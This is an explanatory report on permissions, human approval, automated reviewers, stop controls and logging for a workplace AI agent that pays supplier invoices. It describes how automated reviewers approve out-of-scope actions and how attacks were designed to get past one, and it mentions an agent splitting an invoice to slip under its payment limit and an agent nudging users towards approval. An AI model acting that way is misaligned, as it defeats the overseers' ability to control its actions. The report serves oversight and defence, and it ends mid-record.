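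Withdrawing an agent's access to data stops new reads but doesn't erase what the agent has already copied into its notes or passed to helpers, and those helpers may keep working. Zhou and Zhang describe a design called VERA in which a shared helper keeps its access as long as one valid path of authority to it remains. If both Maya and a colleague had delegated work to the matching helper, it would keep its access through the colleague's delegation after Maya's was withdrawn. The company would still need to end the tasks the helper was doing for Maya.

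### When a tool changes under an old grant

Like a role that allows every action, a grant for "the mail connector" may cover tools the provider adds later. A safer grant would list the tools and the version Maya accepted, so that a new tool stays unavailable until somebody approves it.

Zhou and Zhang describe ETDI, a design in which providers sign each version of a tool's definition and list the permissions the tool needs. The signature lets the company's software confirm who published the definition and detect any later alteration. When the version or the list of permissions changes, the software can stop using the tool and ask for a new approval. A change that sends the company's data to a new recipient needs a new approval, but a spelling correction probably doesn't.

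CapLease applies a similar rule to actions someone has already confirmed. Each record includes the version of the tool's description, and CapLease rejects a call if the versions no longer match. If a tool changes between Maya's confirmation and the payment, the system has to update or narrow the record, or ask her again.

Signatures can't correct a false description. In tests by Xu and colleagues, unsafe actions got through in 97% of cases when a trusted description wrongly marked tools as read-only even though they change things. A signature also doesn't reveal that a mail service has started forwarding messages if its definition stays the same. Comparing versions, as for an effect contract, may reveal such a change, and Zhou and Zhang would include the tool's network traffic in the comparison. Someone then has to decide whether the old grant still covers what the tool does.

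### What existing mechanisms cover

Surapani and colleagues rated ten families of security mechanisms against the requirements of agent authorization. Three of those requirements concern permissions that change while the agent works.

| Requirement | Best rating for any mechanism | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Authority narrows at every step | Complete within its own scope, for tokens such as macaroons | A shared vocabulary that lets services in different systems check the narrowing |
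| Authority ends when the task or the grant ends | Substantial, for short-lived tokens and signed token chains | Withdrawal that reaches helpers, stored data and pending calls |
| Limits apply across calls | Partial, for tracking where data came from and went | A way to limit what the agent gathers according to its task |

The ratings cover only the literature the reviewers examined, up to the middle of 2026. The reviewers think MCP's own authorization rules address neither the first requirement nor the third. Zhou and Zhang add that services differ in whether they can cancel a request, detect a duplicate or report an outcome. They say researchers haven't established what a company can guarantee when its agent uses several services with different abilities.

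The gap in limits across calls is smaller for things that software can count. Xu and colleagues tested CapLease with permissions for one, two, five and ten uses and interrupted it in 12,000 crash tests. They found no extra uses when the service honoured its keys. CapLease only counts uses, but Zhu and Wang's design can handle sums of money. Both are research prototypes, but Maya's company could already use their core check-and-reserve step, which is a long-established database technique.

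Surapani and colleagues focus mainly on information, which is harder to count. An agent might read a supplier's purchase orders, emails and payment history, all with permission, and work out that the supplier is short of cash. The reviewers found no mechanism that calculates how much an agent may learn in total for a given task. Maya's company can cap payments at 20,000 euros a day, but it has no comparable limit on how much its agent may infer about a supplier.

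## When a person must approve, and whether approval works

Software can limit how much Maya's agent pays, but it can't verify that a supplier really has a new bank account. Companies usually leave such questions to a person, who must approve the call before it runs. This protects the company only if the person examines the request, and much of the evidence from 2026 suggests that people often don't.

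### Five forms of approval

In Zhou and Zhang's definition, the person who approves can be the user or a designated reviewer. A company can ask for approval in five ways.

| Form | What the reviewer sees | What a yes allows |
|---|---|---|
| For each call | The tool and its inputs | That one operation |
| For each task | The first call to a tool | Every call to that tool until the task ends |
| For a whole plan | The steps the agent intends to take | All the steps, including those whose inputs the agent hasn't found yet |
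| By a second person | The request, and ideally the documents behind it | The operation, once both people agree |
| Only beyond the grant | The extra permission the agent wants | That permission, for one call or for longer |

Suppose the agent has six invoices to pay. If Maya approves each call, she sees all six suppliers and amounts. If she approves the payment tool for the whole task, she sees only the first payment, perhaps 300 euros, but her approval also covers the sixth, which might be 4,900 euros. If she reviews a plan to pay every invoice that matches its purchase order, she can object before anything happens, but she can't see amounts the agent hasn't read yet. If the agent asks only when a request exceeds the permissions it was granted, she may not be asked about any of the six.

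A second person can catch Maya's mistakes or fraud if they look at the invoice, but they have little to check if they see only her approval.

An approval should also cover only what the person saw. Zhou and Zhang describe a design called SUDP, in which the user approves a standardized description of one operation. A separate custodian holds the credentials and carries out an operation only if it matches the approved description. If Maya approved a payment of 3,200 euros to a supplier, the custodian would reject a call to pay 3,300.

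### When Claude Cowork asks

Whether Claude Cowork asks Maya before using a connector's tool depends on the tool's permission and on the mode she has chosen. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* gives the combinations:

| Tool permission | Manual mode | Auto mode | Skip mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Runs | Runs, but a tool marked as destructive still gets a check or a prompt | Runs |
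| Needs approval | Claude asks | Runs unless an automated check flags it | Runs |
| Always ask | Claude asks | Claude asks | Claude asks |
| Blocked | Refused | Refused | Refused |

So Manual mode is the only mode in which the label "Needs approval" guarantees that the agent will ask Maya. Anthropic's *Manage custom roles on Enterprise plans*, however, describes the label as meaning that members "confirm each call". If Maya's company relied on that description to control changes to bank details and she worked in Auto mode, the agent might change them without asking her.

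Members can use Auto mode unless an administrator turns it off. Anthropic is making it the default for new tasks on Team plans. On Enterprise plans, new tasks still start in Manual mode, except in the side panel of the Chrome browser. Members can switch to Auto during a session wherever it is available, so making Manual the default isn't enough. Maya's company should turn Auto off for staff who handle payments, or for everyone if its settings don't allow that. It should then try a change to a made-up supplier to confirm that the approval prompt appears.

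A separate administrator setting controls whether members can permanently approve connector tools that change something (write tools). The setting is off by default. While it is off, members have to approve these tools for each task, and Cowork ignores any permanent approvals they saved earlier.

Read-only tools are exempt from approval, but only if the connector marks them as read-only. According to Anthropic, most custom connectors don't mark their tools, so every tool on them requires approval. If Maya's company built its own accounting connector without these marks, looking up a purchase order would need the same approval as changing the ledger. Adding the marks would remove many unnecessary approval requests. The company should be more careful with marks from other developers, which may be false.

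"Always ask", which Anthropic is still introducing, lets members keep the approval prompt for a particular tool in every mode. However, the agent may reach the same information through another tool, and choosing "Always allow" later, even on a phone, cancels the setting. When Maya answers a prompt, her answer replaces the automated check for that call. If nobody is there to answer, a scheduled task may wait or finish without the tool. Maya can avoid this by approving a tool for all future runs of that task, but then nobody reviews the individual calls.

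Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's chat mode prompted the user for every action that a permission covered, and they found no way to approve actions in advance. They also couldn't set any permissions for the remote browser that ChatGPT's agent mode operates. They conclude that commercial agents tend to offer either frequent prompts or an automated reviewer that users can barely inspect or control.

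Since then, the trend has been towards automated review. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), recent versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan. A project's own files, which a stranger may have written, can't switch that mode on. Rules that forbid an action still apply in every mode, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*.

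### Do people read the prompts?

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so these rates don't prove that users were careless. Users seem to engage more with a plan than with a single command, since they rejected 39% of Claude's plans. But a programmer may reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the rejection rate is weak evidence that users would notice a dangerous step.

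To measure attention directly, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these requests. They refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

According to the published counts, the testers would have added little to the automated reviewer. The reviewer and the tester both stopped 137 commands, only the reviewer stopped another 800, only the tester stopped 6, and neither stopped the remaining 110. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the reviewer alone and 143 for the testers alone.

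Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making automated review the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had less at stake than programmers working on their own code. Neither fact easily explains the drop during a session, because the testers who saw the command late were doing the same kind of work as those who saw it early.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), an independent study, found people more attentive. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked. Participants either reviewed every action for approval, answered only the questions that an automated reviewer passed on, or wrote standing rules beforehand.

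| Design | Average number of prompts | Average time spent | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 59.6% |
| Automated reviewer asks about some | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 53.9% |
| Participant's own standing rules | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 39.6% |

In the second group, the reviewer had referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, so these ran only when a participant approved them. This happened 142 times out of 308, and better detection by the software wouldn't have prevented any of those cases.

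Participants who were asked to approve each action were selective. 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Some may have welcomed the call even though nobody had requested it, so an approval in this study isn't necessarily a lapse of attention. Participants also had no real money or data at stake.

### How experience changes supervision

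People also change how they oversee an agent as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for newer users.

Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may be partly right, but interruptions are a poor measure of safety. People most often interrupted to supply technical details or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). An interruption can also come too late. Maya may not be able to recall a payment, whereas a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file.

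The same study classified nearly a million tool calls made through Anthropic's programming interface. About 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. A model made these judgments from limited context, and almost half the calls concerned software engineering. The results suggest that mistakes in most current agent work can be undone, so this work is a doubtful guide to how people should supervise payments.

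By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned permission prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking them. In 31, the prompt hadn't told users enough to judge the action. These reports can't show how often skipping prompts leads to damage, because people don't report the sessions that go well.

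### Consent fatigue

NIST warns that an agent that asks for approval too often teaches people to click "allow" just to keep the work moving. It compares this with attacks in which criminals send someone repeated sign-in notifications until the person accepts one, although here the agent itself sends the requests and no attacker is needed.

Consent fatigue also undermines accountability. If Maya clicks through hundreds of prompts and one is for a fraudulent payment, the log will show that she approved it, even though she never judged it. An investigator would learn very little from that record.

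If the agent makes 240 tool calls in a day and Maya takes 15 seconds to approve each one, she spends an hour on approvals. In 15 seconds she can read a supplier's name and an amount, but she can't open the invoice. She reaches her fiftieth prompt after twelve and a half minutes, with 190 still to come. At the same point in Anthropic's experiment, testers caught about one dangerous command in twenty.

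If the company asks her only about the day's 12 payments and she takes two minutes over each, she spends 24 minutes and has 36 minutes of the original hour left for other work. Two minutes gives her time to compare the invoice with the purchase order and the bank account with the company's records.

The other 228 calls now run without her approval, even if one of them emails a supplier its competitor's prices. Asking her to approve fewer calls is therefore safe only to the extent that permissions, argument checks and data labels restrict the calls she no longer sees.

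### When an agent asks for a password

An agent can ask Maya for information as well as approval, which MCP terms elicitation. For example, it might ask for a purchase order number that is missing from an invoice. NIST warns that agents can also use elicitation to request passwords or other sensitive information. If Maya typed in her banking password, the agent could sign in as her and bypass the limits on its own access.

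The protocol's specification includes a warning against using elicitation for sensitive information, but Maya can still answer such a request. The company can tell its staff to enter passwords only on the service's own sign-in page, never in the agent's window. People who are used to complying with an agent's requests will find this rule harder to follow.

NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as one way to reduce the number of prompts and help keep sensitive information out of them. With a flight plan, a person agrees in advance to what the agent will do. NIST describes such practices as still developing.

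### Reusing earlier answers

Another way to reduce prompts is to let people decide once and reuse the answer. In Yan's study, one group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions the rules were meant to settle.

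When asked for approval, the rules group approved two thirds of the unrequested actions it saw. Of the 148 unrequested actions that ran, participants had approved 133 individually, and 15 ran under an "allow" rule. After statistical adjustment, the group's blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of people asked to approve every action. The gap between the rules group and the automated-review group was smaller and wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan also recruited some participants later for the rules group alone, so the groups weren't fully randomized.

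Standing rules also depend on software sorting tools into the right categories. Yan had a language model do this from the tools' names, descriptions and inputs. In a simulation, a "never" rule missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of those it shouldn't have. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. Yan doesn't consider the sorting reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself.

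ConLeash, the system in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), reuses an approval only for later calls that stay within limits on the tool and its inputs. With such a system, Maya's approval of one payment might also cover later payments to the same supplier and account, up to the same amount. She would have to approve any payment to a new account. ConLeash's user study had 16 participants, too few to measure how often people set the limits too wide.

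A more ambitious approach is to have software predict whether a person would approve. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) studied how people decide whether an agent may use their data, so that software could make the decision for them. But past approvals may not reflect what people want. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. If Maya approves everything at the end of the month because she is in a hurry, a system trained on her answers could wrongly infer that she doesn't mind.

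### Automated reviewers

Claude Code's auto mode gives many approval decisions to a second model, which reviews the agent's tool calls. The reviewer sees those calls and the user's messages, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. So the agent can't use its explanations to sway the reviewer, and an instruction hidden in a web page doesn't reach the reviewer directly. A quick first pass clears most of the calls it receives, and a slower second pass reasons about the rest. After the reviewer blocks three calls in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

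Anthropic first tested the reviewer on 10,000 ordinary calls by its own staff, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. At that rate, it would wrongly block about one of Maya's 240 calls a day. The reviewer also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a code change as permission to overwrite the change's history.

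Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later tested the reviewer with artificial attacks designed to get past it. The reviewer missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found much worse results. They tested the reviewers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of the actions that went beyond the task's permitted scope, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%. The reviewers also blocked between 10% and 37% of the permitted actions, and the researchers found no statistically significant evidence that they could distinguish permitted actions from those outside the scope.

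The tasks help explain the difference from Anthropic's figures. In one, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but didn't say whose. The benchmark allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the reviewer let it delete somebody else's. Of the 143 forbidden actions in the study, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tools' results. No reviewer, human or automated, could have known these rules from that material, though a careful one might have asked.

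Stronger models didn't solve the problem. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more forbidden actions with a larger model. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second pass, which Claude Code counts as a block. Claude Code also wrongly blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions from simulated banking and Slack tasks, up from 23.

Stating the missing rules helped far more. Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request, for example that the agent could delete only files belonging to a particular person and project. The reviewers then judged the same actions again.

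| Reviewer | Forbidden actions approved, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The added sentences came from the benchmark's own answers, so real users would rarely write such complete ones. The reviewers were also inconsistent. In three rounds with the original requests, Claude Code's reviewer missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 forbidden actions. But when the agents repeated the tasks with the rules stated, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. For Maya's company, spelling out which suppliers and invoices a task covers may help more than buying a better reviewer.

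Most of these error rates come from programming and computer administration. Anthropic uses what it learned there in its other products but says the published data apply specifically to Claude Code. It advises people to watch closely, or return to manual approval, when the work involves money, important files or messages sent in their name.

### What the prompt shows

A person can't give real approval to something they don't understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but permits whatever code the file contains. The prompt shows the command, and the person needs to know its effects. A payments tool can have the same fault:

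```text
Allow update_supplier?
{"id": "S-1042", "account": "NL00EXAM0123456789"}
```

A better prompt for the same call might read:

```text
Change the bank account of supplier S-1042?
Current account:  ends in 2210, used for 31 payments
New account:      ends in 6789, never used before
Source:           email received today from outside the company
If this is wrong: later payments will go to the new account,
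                  and the bank may be unable to return them
```

The last line is there because *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that approval prompts should show whether an action can be undone. The software should take these facts from the supplier records and the mail system, because an agent misled by the email might describe the change as already verified.

Clear wording doesn't always stop people from approving actions they didn't request. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved, but people who had to approve or reject every action still let 40% of the unrequested ones through.

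*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines 22 agent systems to find design features that regulators could require. One is a visible record of the agent's steps, which has to be detailed enough to reveal a problem but short enough to read. Another is a way to interrupt the agent or take over from it, for which designers have to decide whether an action already under way stops at once, finishes or is reversed.

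Some of the systems also have a watch mode, in which the agent continues on a sensitive site only while the user supervises. Feng and colleagues compare it with Tesla's driving software, which requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel but can't ensure that they pay attention. They also warn that an agent might learn to nudge users towards approval, which is another reason for software other than the agent to write the approval prompt.

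### How often to ask

The argument for frequent approval is that it can catch problems nobody foresaw. A rule covers only the dangers its author thought of, but Maya may notice that an invoice looks odd for a reason nobody wrote down. She also knows what she meant by her request, which automated reviewers often misjudge. Yan's results are the best evidence for this view. The people who approved every action blocked the most unrequested ones and took only 22 seconds longer than the automated-review group.

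But those people made only 18 decisions, at about eight seconds each. Anthropic's testers did much worse after 50 prompts, and Maya would face 240 every day. The two studies differ too much to compare their percentages directly, but together they suggest that asking a person to approve every action works best when there are few actions to approve.

The same reasoning applies to a second approver. If two people each catch 60% of bad requests and judge independently, together they catch 1 − 0.4² = 84%. If fatigue lowers each person's rate to 5%, together they catch just under 10%. The actual rates may be lower, because a second person who knows that Maya has already approved a payment may check it less closely.

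## What human control should be required for each kind of action

Maya can't properly review 240 calls a day, so her company has to choose which actions wait for a person to review them. European law determines part of that choice for a few kinds of workplace agent, but leaves almost all of it to the company for an agent that handles invoices.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. It requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly, override or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state with a stop button or similar control. They must also be able to stay aware of automation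 bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. How strict the oversight must be depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organization that uses the system, to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. The deployer must keep any of the system's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months. An employer must also inform the affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

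Neither article requires a person to approve every action. The Act requires this only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two qualified people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Most workplace agents fall outside these rules. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* mentions employment, education and access to essential services among them. The list covers agents that filter job applications, evaluate employees or rate a private person's creditworthiness, but not agents that pay suppliers. A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk class if it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless it profiles people.

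An agent's class can change with its use. If Maya's company had the invoice agent rate the clerks on how quickly they answer its questions, the agent would be evaluating employees, which is a high-risk purpose. The company might then count as a provider itself, because it would have given an ordinary system that purpose. The Act also applies to foreign developers that sell in the EU, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

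Articles 14 and 26 don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Measures to support staff's understanding of AI | Already applies |
| Articles 14 and 26, for uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
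| Articles 14 and 26, for AI covered by EU product safety law | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems for public authorities that were on the market before these dates | 2 August 2030 |

Other high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A hiring agent whose developer keeps replacing the model may soon lose its exemption, although the amendments don't make entirely clear which changes count as significant.

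The first row of the table applies to Maya's company today. Until July, the company had to ensure that its staff understood AI well enough. Now it only has to take measures that support their learning. Providers must also now design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, which affects the emails the agent sends to suppliers.

The amendments also introduce fines for breaking Article 25(4), which could apply to connectors. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its tools and services to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. It exempts most free and open-source tools, so it would not apply to many MCP servers.

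### Decisions about individual people

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already applies, whatever the AI Act's timetable. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and specific laws. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

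A supplier that is a limited company has no such right, but a freelance translator does. Article 22 wouldn't apply to paying her on time. But if the invoice agent decided that her invoices looked fraudulent, stopped her payments and removed her from the approved suppliers, the effect on her income could be large enough for the article to apply.

The rule might still cover the decision even if Maya had to click "confirm." European data protection authorities wrote in their 2018 guidelines that human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a score can itself be the decision if a lender relies on it heavily. So an agent that only recommends blocking the translator might be making the decision if the clerks always follow its recommendations.

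### What official guidance adds

The guidance written specifically for agents is voluntary, and much of it is unfinished. The February 2026 concept paper by Booth and colleagues consists largely of questions, including how to tie an agent's identity to a human's when a person has to authorize something. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST has published a summary of the responses and now takes comments on a rolling basis, according to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of the NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project. In November, Galluzzo still described the demonstration project as planned.

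The page now refers to "SI agents" because an executive order of 29 September 2026 required US departments to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The project covers the same agents as before.

SP 800-53 is NIST's general catalogue of security controls, and an overlay adapts it to one kind of system. NIST plans one overlay for single agents and another for groups of agents. So far it has published an outline of an overlay for predictive AI, but no draft for either kind of agent. It announced its final guidelines on protecting access tokens on 15 September (NIST, 2026).

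NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) addresses intervention more directly. Its ten practices are mainly for organizations that train or evaluate very capable agents, though they may also apply to companies that use such agents. They cover incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, but not actions directed by an attacker. If Maya's agent split an invoice to get under its payment limit, that could be such an incident, unless a prompt injection caused it. A company needs a response that works in both cases, since it won't know at first which one it is dealing with.

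The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, recommends limiting an agent's autonomy, tools and data before deployment, and defining significant checkpoints at which a person must approve the agent's actions.

| Guidance | Tool access | Named responsibility | Intervention | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's concept paper | How to set least privilege when an agent's actions are hard to predict | How to link an agent's actions to a person's authorization | Anything from human approval to autonomous action | The answers, and how to stop an agent in the middle of a task |
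| NIST's planned overlays | Existing controls, such as least privilege | Existing controls on accounts and audit records | Existing controls on incident response | How to adapt all of these to agents |
| The key practices | Technical controls set up in advance | Staff who are ready to respond | Shutdown, then a check of the containment before restarting | Which everyday actions need approval |
| Singapore's framework | Limits on tools and data | People who are meaningfully accountable | Approval at checkpoints | Where each organization puts its checkpoints |

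A company could follow all of this and still not know whether its agent may pay 3,000 euros without asking.

### An owner and a limit

Together, the laws, the guidance and the research on agents support six requirements: a named owner, limited permissions, approval matched to an action's consequences, a working way to stop the agent, a record that links each action to a person and a permission grant, and a way to contest actions and repair their effects. No single source contains all six, and only parts of the list are legal duties.

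Guidance from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its foreign counterparts recommends giving each agent its own identity with narrow privileges, Enterprise Security Tech reports. Surace, quoted in the same article, adds that every agent should have a human owner who signs off on what it can do and which risks it may take. The agent's registration has to name the owner, but that is little evidence that the owner controls the agent. A better test is to phone the owner without warning, ask what the agent is allowed to do, and have them suspend it during the call. An owner who has to file a ticket with the IT department to do this doesn't control the agent. The owner's deputy should be able to pass the same test when the owner is away.

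The company should test the limits on the agent's permissions without involving the model. If a tester asks the agent to pay 6,200 euros and the model declines, that doesn't show whether the payments server would have blocked the payment. The tester should use the agent's credentials to send forbidden requests straight to the connector: a payment of 5,001 euros, a payment that takes the day's total to 20,001, and a payment to an account nobody has approved. Each of these must fail, and a permitted payment must go through. The tester should then try the other routes to the bank, such as Maya's browser.

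### Which actions should wait for a person

Four criteria matter most here: whether the action can be undone, how much money is involved, whom it affects, and how far text from outsiders has shaped it. A small calculation shows how they fit together. Let *p* be the probability that a proposed action is wrong, *L* the loss the company couldn't recover, *d* the share of wrong actions that a reviewer catches, and *c* the cost of one review. Review is worth its cost when

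p × d × L > c

Suppose Maya's two-minute review of a payment costs 1 euro, and she catches 60% of wrong payments, about the rate in Yan's study among people who had to approve every action. If one payment in 3,000 is wrong and the money is never recovered, review pays for itself on payments above 1 ÷ (0.6 × 1/3,000) = 5,000 euros, which is also the agent's limit. For a payment of 3,000 euros, review would pay for itself only if more than one payment in 1,800 were wrong.

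The result is very different for a change to a supplier's bank details. Suppose the company pays the supplier 3,000 euros a month and would notice a fraud after two payments, so *L* is 6,000 euros. A phone call to the supplier takes 15 minutes, costs 7.50 euros and catches 90% of false requests. The call is worth making if more than one request in 720 is false. The actual share of false requests is probably much higher, because asking to change an account is a standard form of invoice fraud.

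These numbers are invented, and a company would have to estimate its own. In the formula, the amount and the chance of recovery determine *L*. An email can't be recalled once the supplier has read it, and a bank transfer can often be recovered only if the recipient cooperates. Outside text raises *p*, and an attacker can raise it deliberately, so last year's error rate is a poor guide for any action that a stranger's email can trigger.

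The formula counts only harm to the company. If the agent sends one supplier's prices to another, the first supplier bears much of the loss and never agreed to the risk. The translator's lost income isn't included in *L* either. Where an action could seriously hurt an outsider, the company should require approval even if the formula doesn't justify it.

In the table, the head of accounts payable owns all five actions.

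| Action | Limit in software | Approval | What a stop has to do | What the record has to include | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading an invoice | Shared mailbox and related orders only | None | End access to documents | Every document opened | Find out where the contents went |
| Drafting a reply | The drafting tool can't send | None | Leave the draft unsent | The sources used in the draft | Delete the draft |
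| Sending the reply | The supplier's registered address, and no data about other suppliers | None for a standard question about the supplier's own invoice; otherwise a person | Hold all outgoing mail | The final text and recipient | Send a correction and warn anyone whose data leaked |
| Paying 3,000 euros | Approved account, open purchase order, one payment per invoice, daily limit | None if everything matches; otherwise a person | Block new payments and follow up those already sent | The invoice, the order, the account and the bank's receipt | Ask the bank for a recall or the supplier for a refund |
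| Changing bank details | The agent can propose a change but not make it | A person, after calling the supplier | Freeze payments to that supplier | Both accounts, the source of the request and the call | Restore the old account and check every payment since |

Reading needs no approval, even though an invoice may contain a prompt injection. Maya couldn't reliably spot an injection when asked to approve opening a file, and the restrictions on sending and paying limit the damage it can do.

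The software can check everything Maya would check in two minutes: the supplier, the account, the order and the amount. Her review adds more when one of them doesn't match. The payment row is therefore reasonable, though some people will find it lax for 3,000 euros. These checks don't cover goods that never arrived, so the company should also require a delivery record before payment.

To confirm a change to bank details, the person has to call a number that was on file before the request came in, because a number in a fraudulent email would reach the fraudster. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical procurement agent that changes suppliers' bank details during a data "fix", and the finance system approves the change automatically. Maya's company should look for automatic approvals like this in its own accounting software, since they would let a change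 through without the call even if the agent did nothing unusual.

SpruceID, a digital identity software company, told NIST that an agent's request for extra permission should make sense on its own, so that someone can review it later or without context. That is a good standard for the request Maya receives. SpruceID would also let another authorized agent answer such requests. If an agent answered a request about bank details, there would be no phone call, and the call is the reason for asking anyone.

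To test the approval step, the company first checks that the change can't run without approval. It then occasionally mixes false requests in with the real ones and counts how many the reviewers reject. Staff should know that this happens, but not when. Measuring the miss rate this way takes time. If the reviewers catch all 12 false requests in a year, their true miss rate could still be as high as 22%, at the 95% confidence level.

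### A stop that works

Ending the program that runs the agent is easy but may not leave things in a safe state. A helper could still be running, an email could be waiting in a queue, or a payment could be on its way to the bank.

So the stop has to act at the connectors and mustn't rely on the model to obey an instruction to stop. It should block new calls from the agent and its helpers, cancel their tokens, hold unsent mail, and list the actions whose outcome is unknown. It mustn't erase the agent's records, which an investigator will need.

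Anyone on the team, including the temporary worker, should be able to stop the agent, because a needless stop only delays some invoices. The owner should decide whether to restart it. NIST, NSA and CISA likewise list checking and strengthening an agent's containment as a separate step before the agent resumes work.

The company can test the stop with a made-up supplier and a test account. The agent and two helpers start paying 20 small invoices, someone presses stop after the fifth, and the company counts the payments submitted after that. It should also check that the list of unknown outcomes is right, and time the whole process with someone who has never pressed the button before.

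Even a perfect stop mechanism depends on somebody noticing the problem. At one payment every ten seconds, an agent gone wrong could use up its daily limit in under a minute, while Maya is getting coffee. The limit caps that day's loss at 20,000 euros, and stopping the agent keeps it from spending another 20,000 the next day.

### What a log entry should contain

According to Kotz, two industry coalitions asked NIST for durable logs that separate what a person intended from what the agent did. Such logs would help in cases like Bradshaw's scenario, where the evidence is scattered across chat traces, prompt fragments and tool logs, none of which is complete.

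NIST's general catalogue already requires an audit record to establish what happened, when and where, what caused it, how it ended and who was involved. An agent's record also needs the grant, the approval if there was one, and the documents behind the action. For a payment of 3,000 euros, an entry might look like this:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-04T10:42:07Z",
  "action": "create_payment",
  "arguments": {
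    "supplier": "S-1042",
    "invoice": "7802",
    "amount": 3000,
    "currency": "EUR",
    "account": "ends in 2210"
  },
  "agent": "invoice-agent, configuration 14",
  "acting_for": "maya@company.example",
  "request": "Pay this week's matched invoices",
  "grant": "G-88",
  "approved_by": null,
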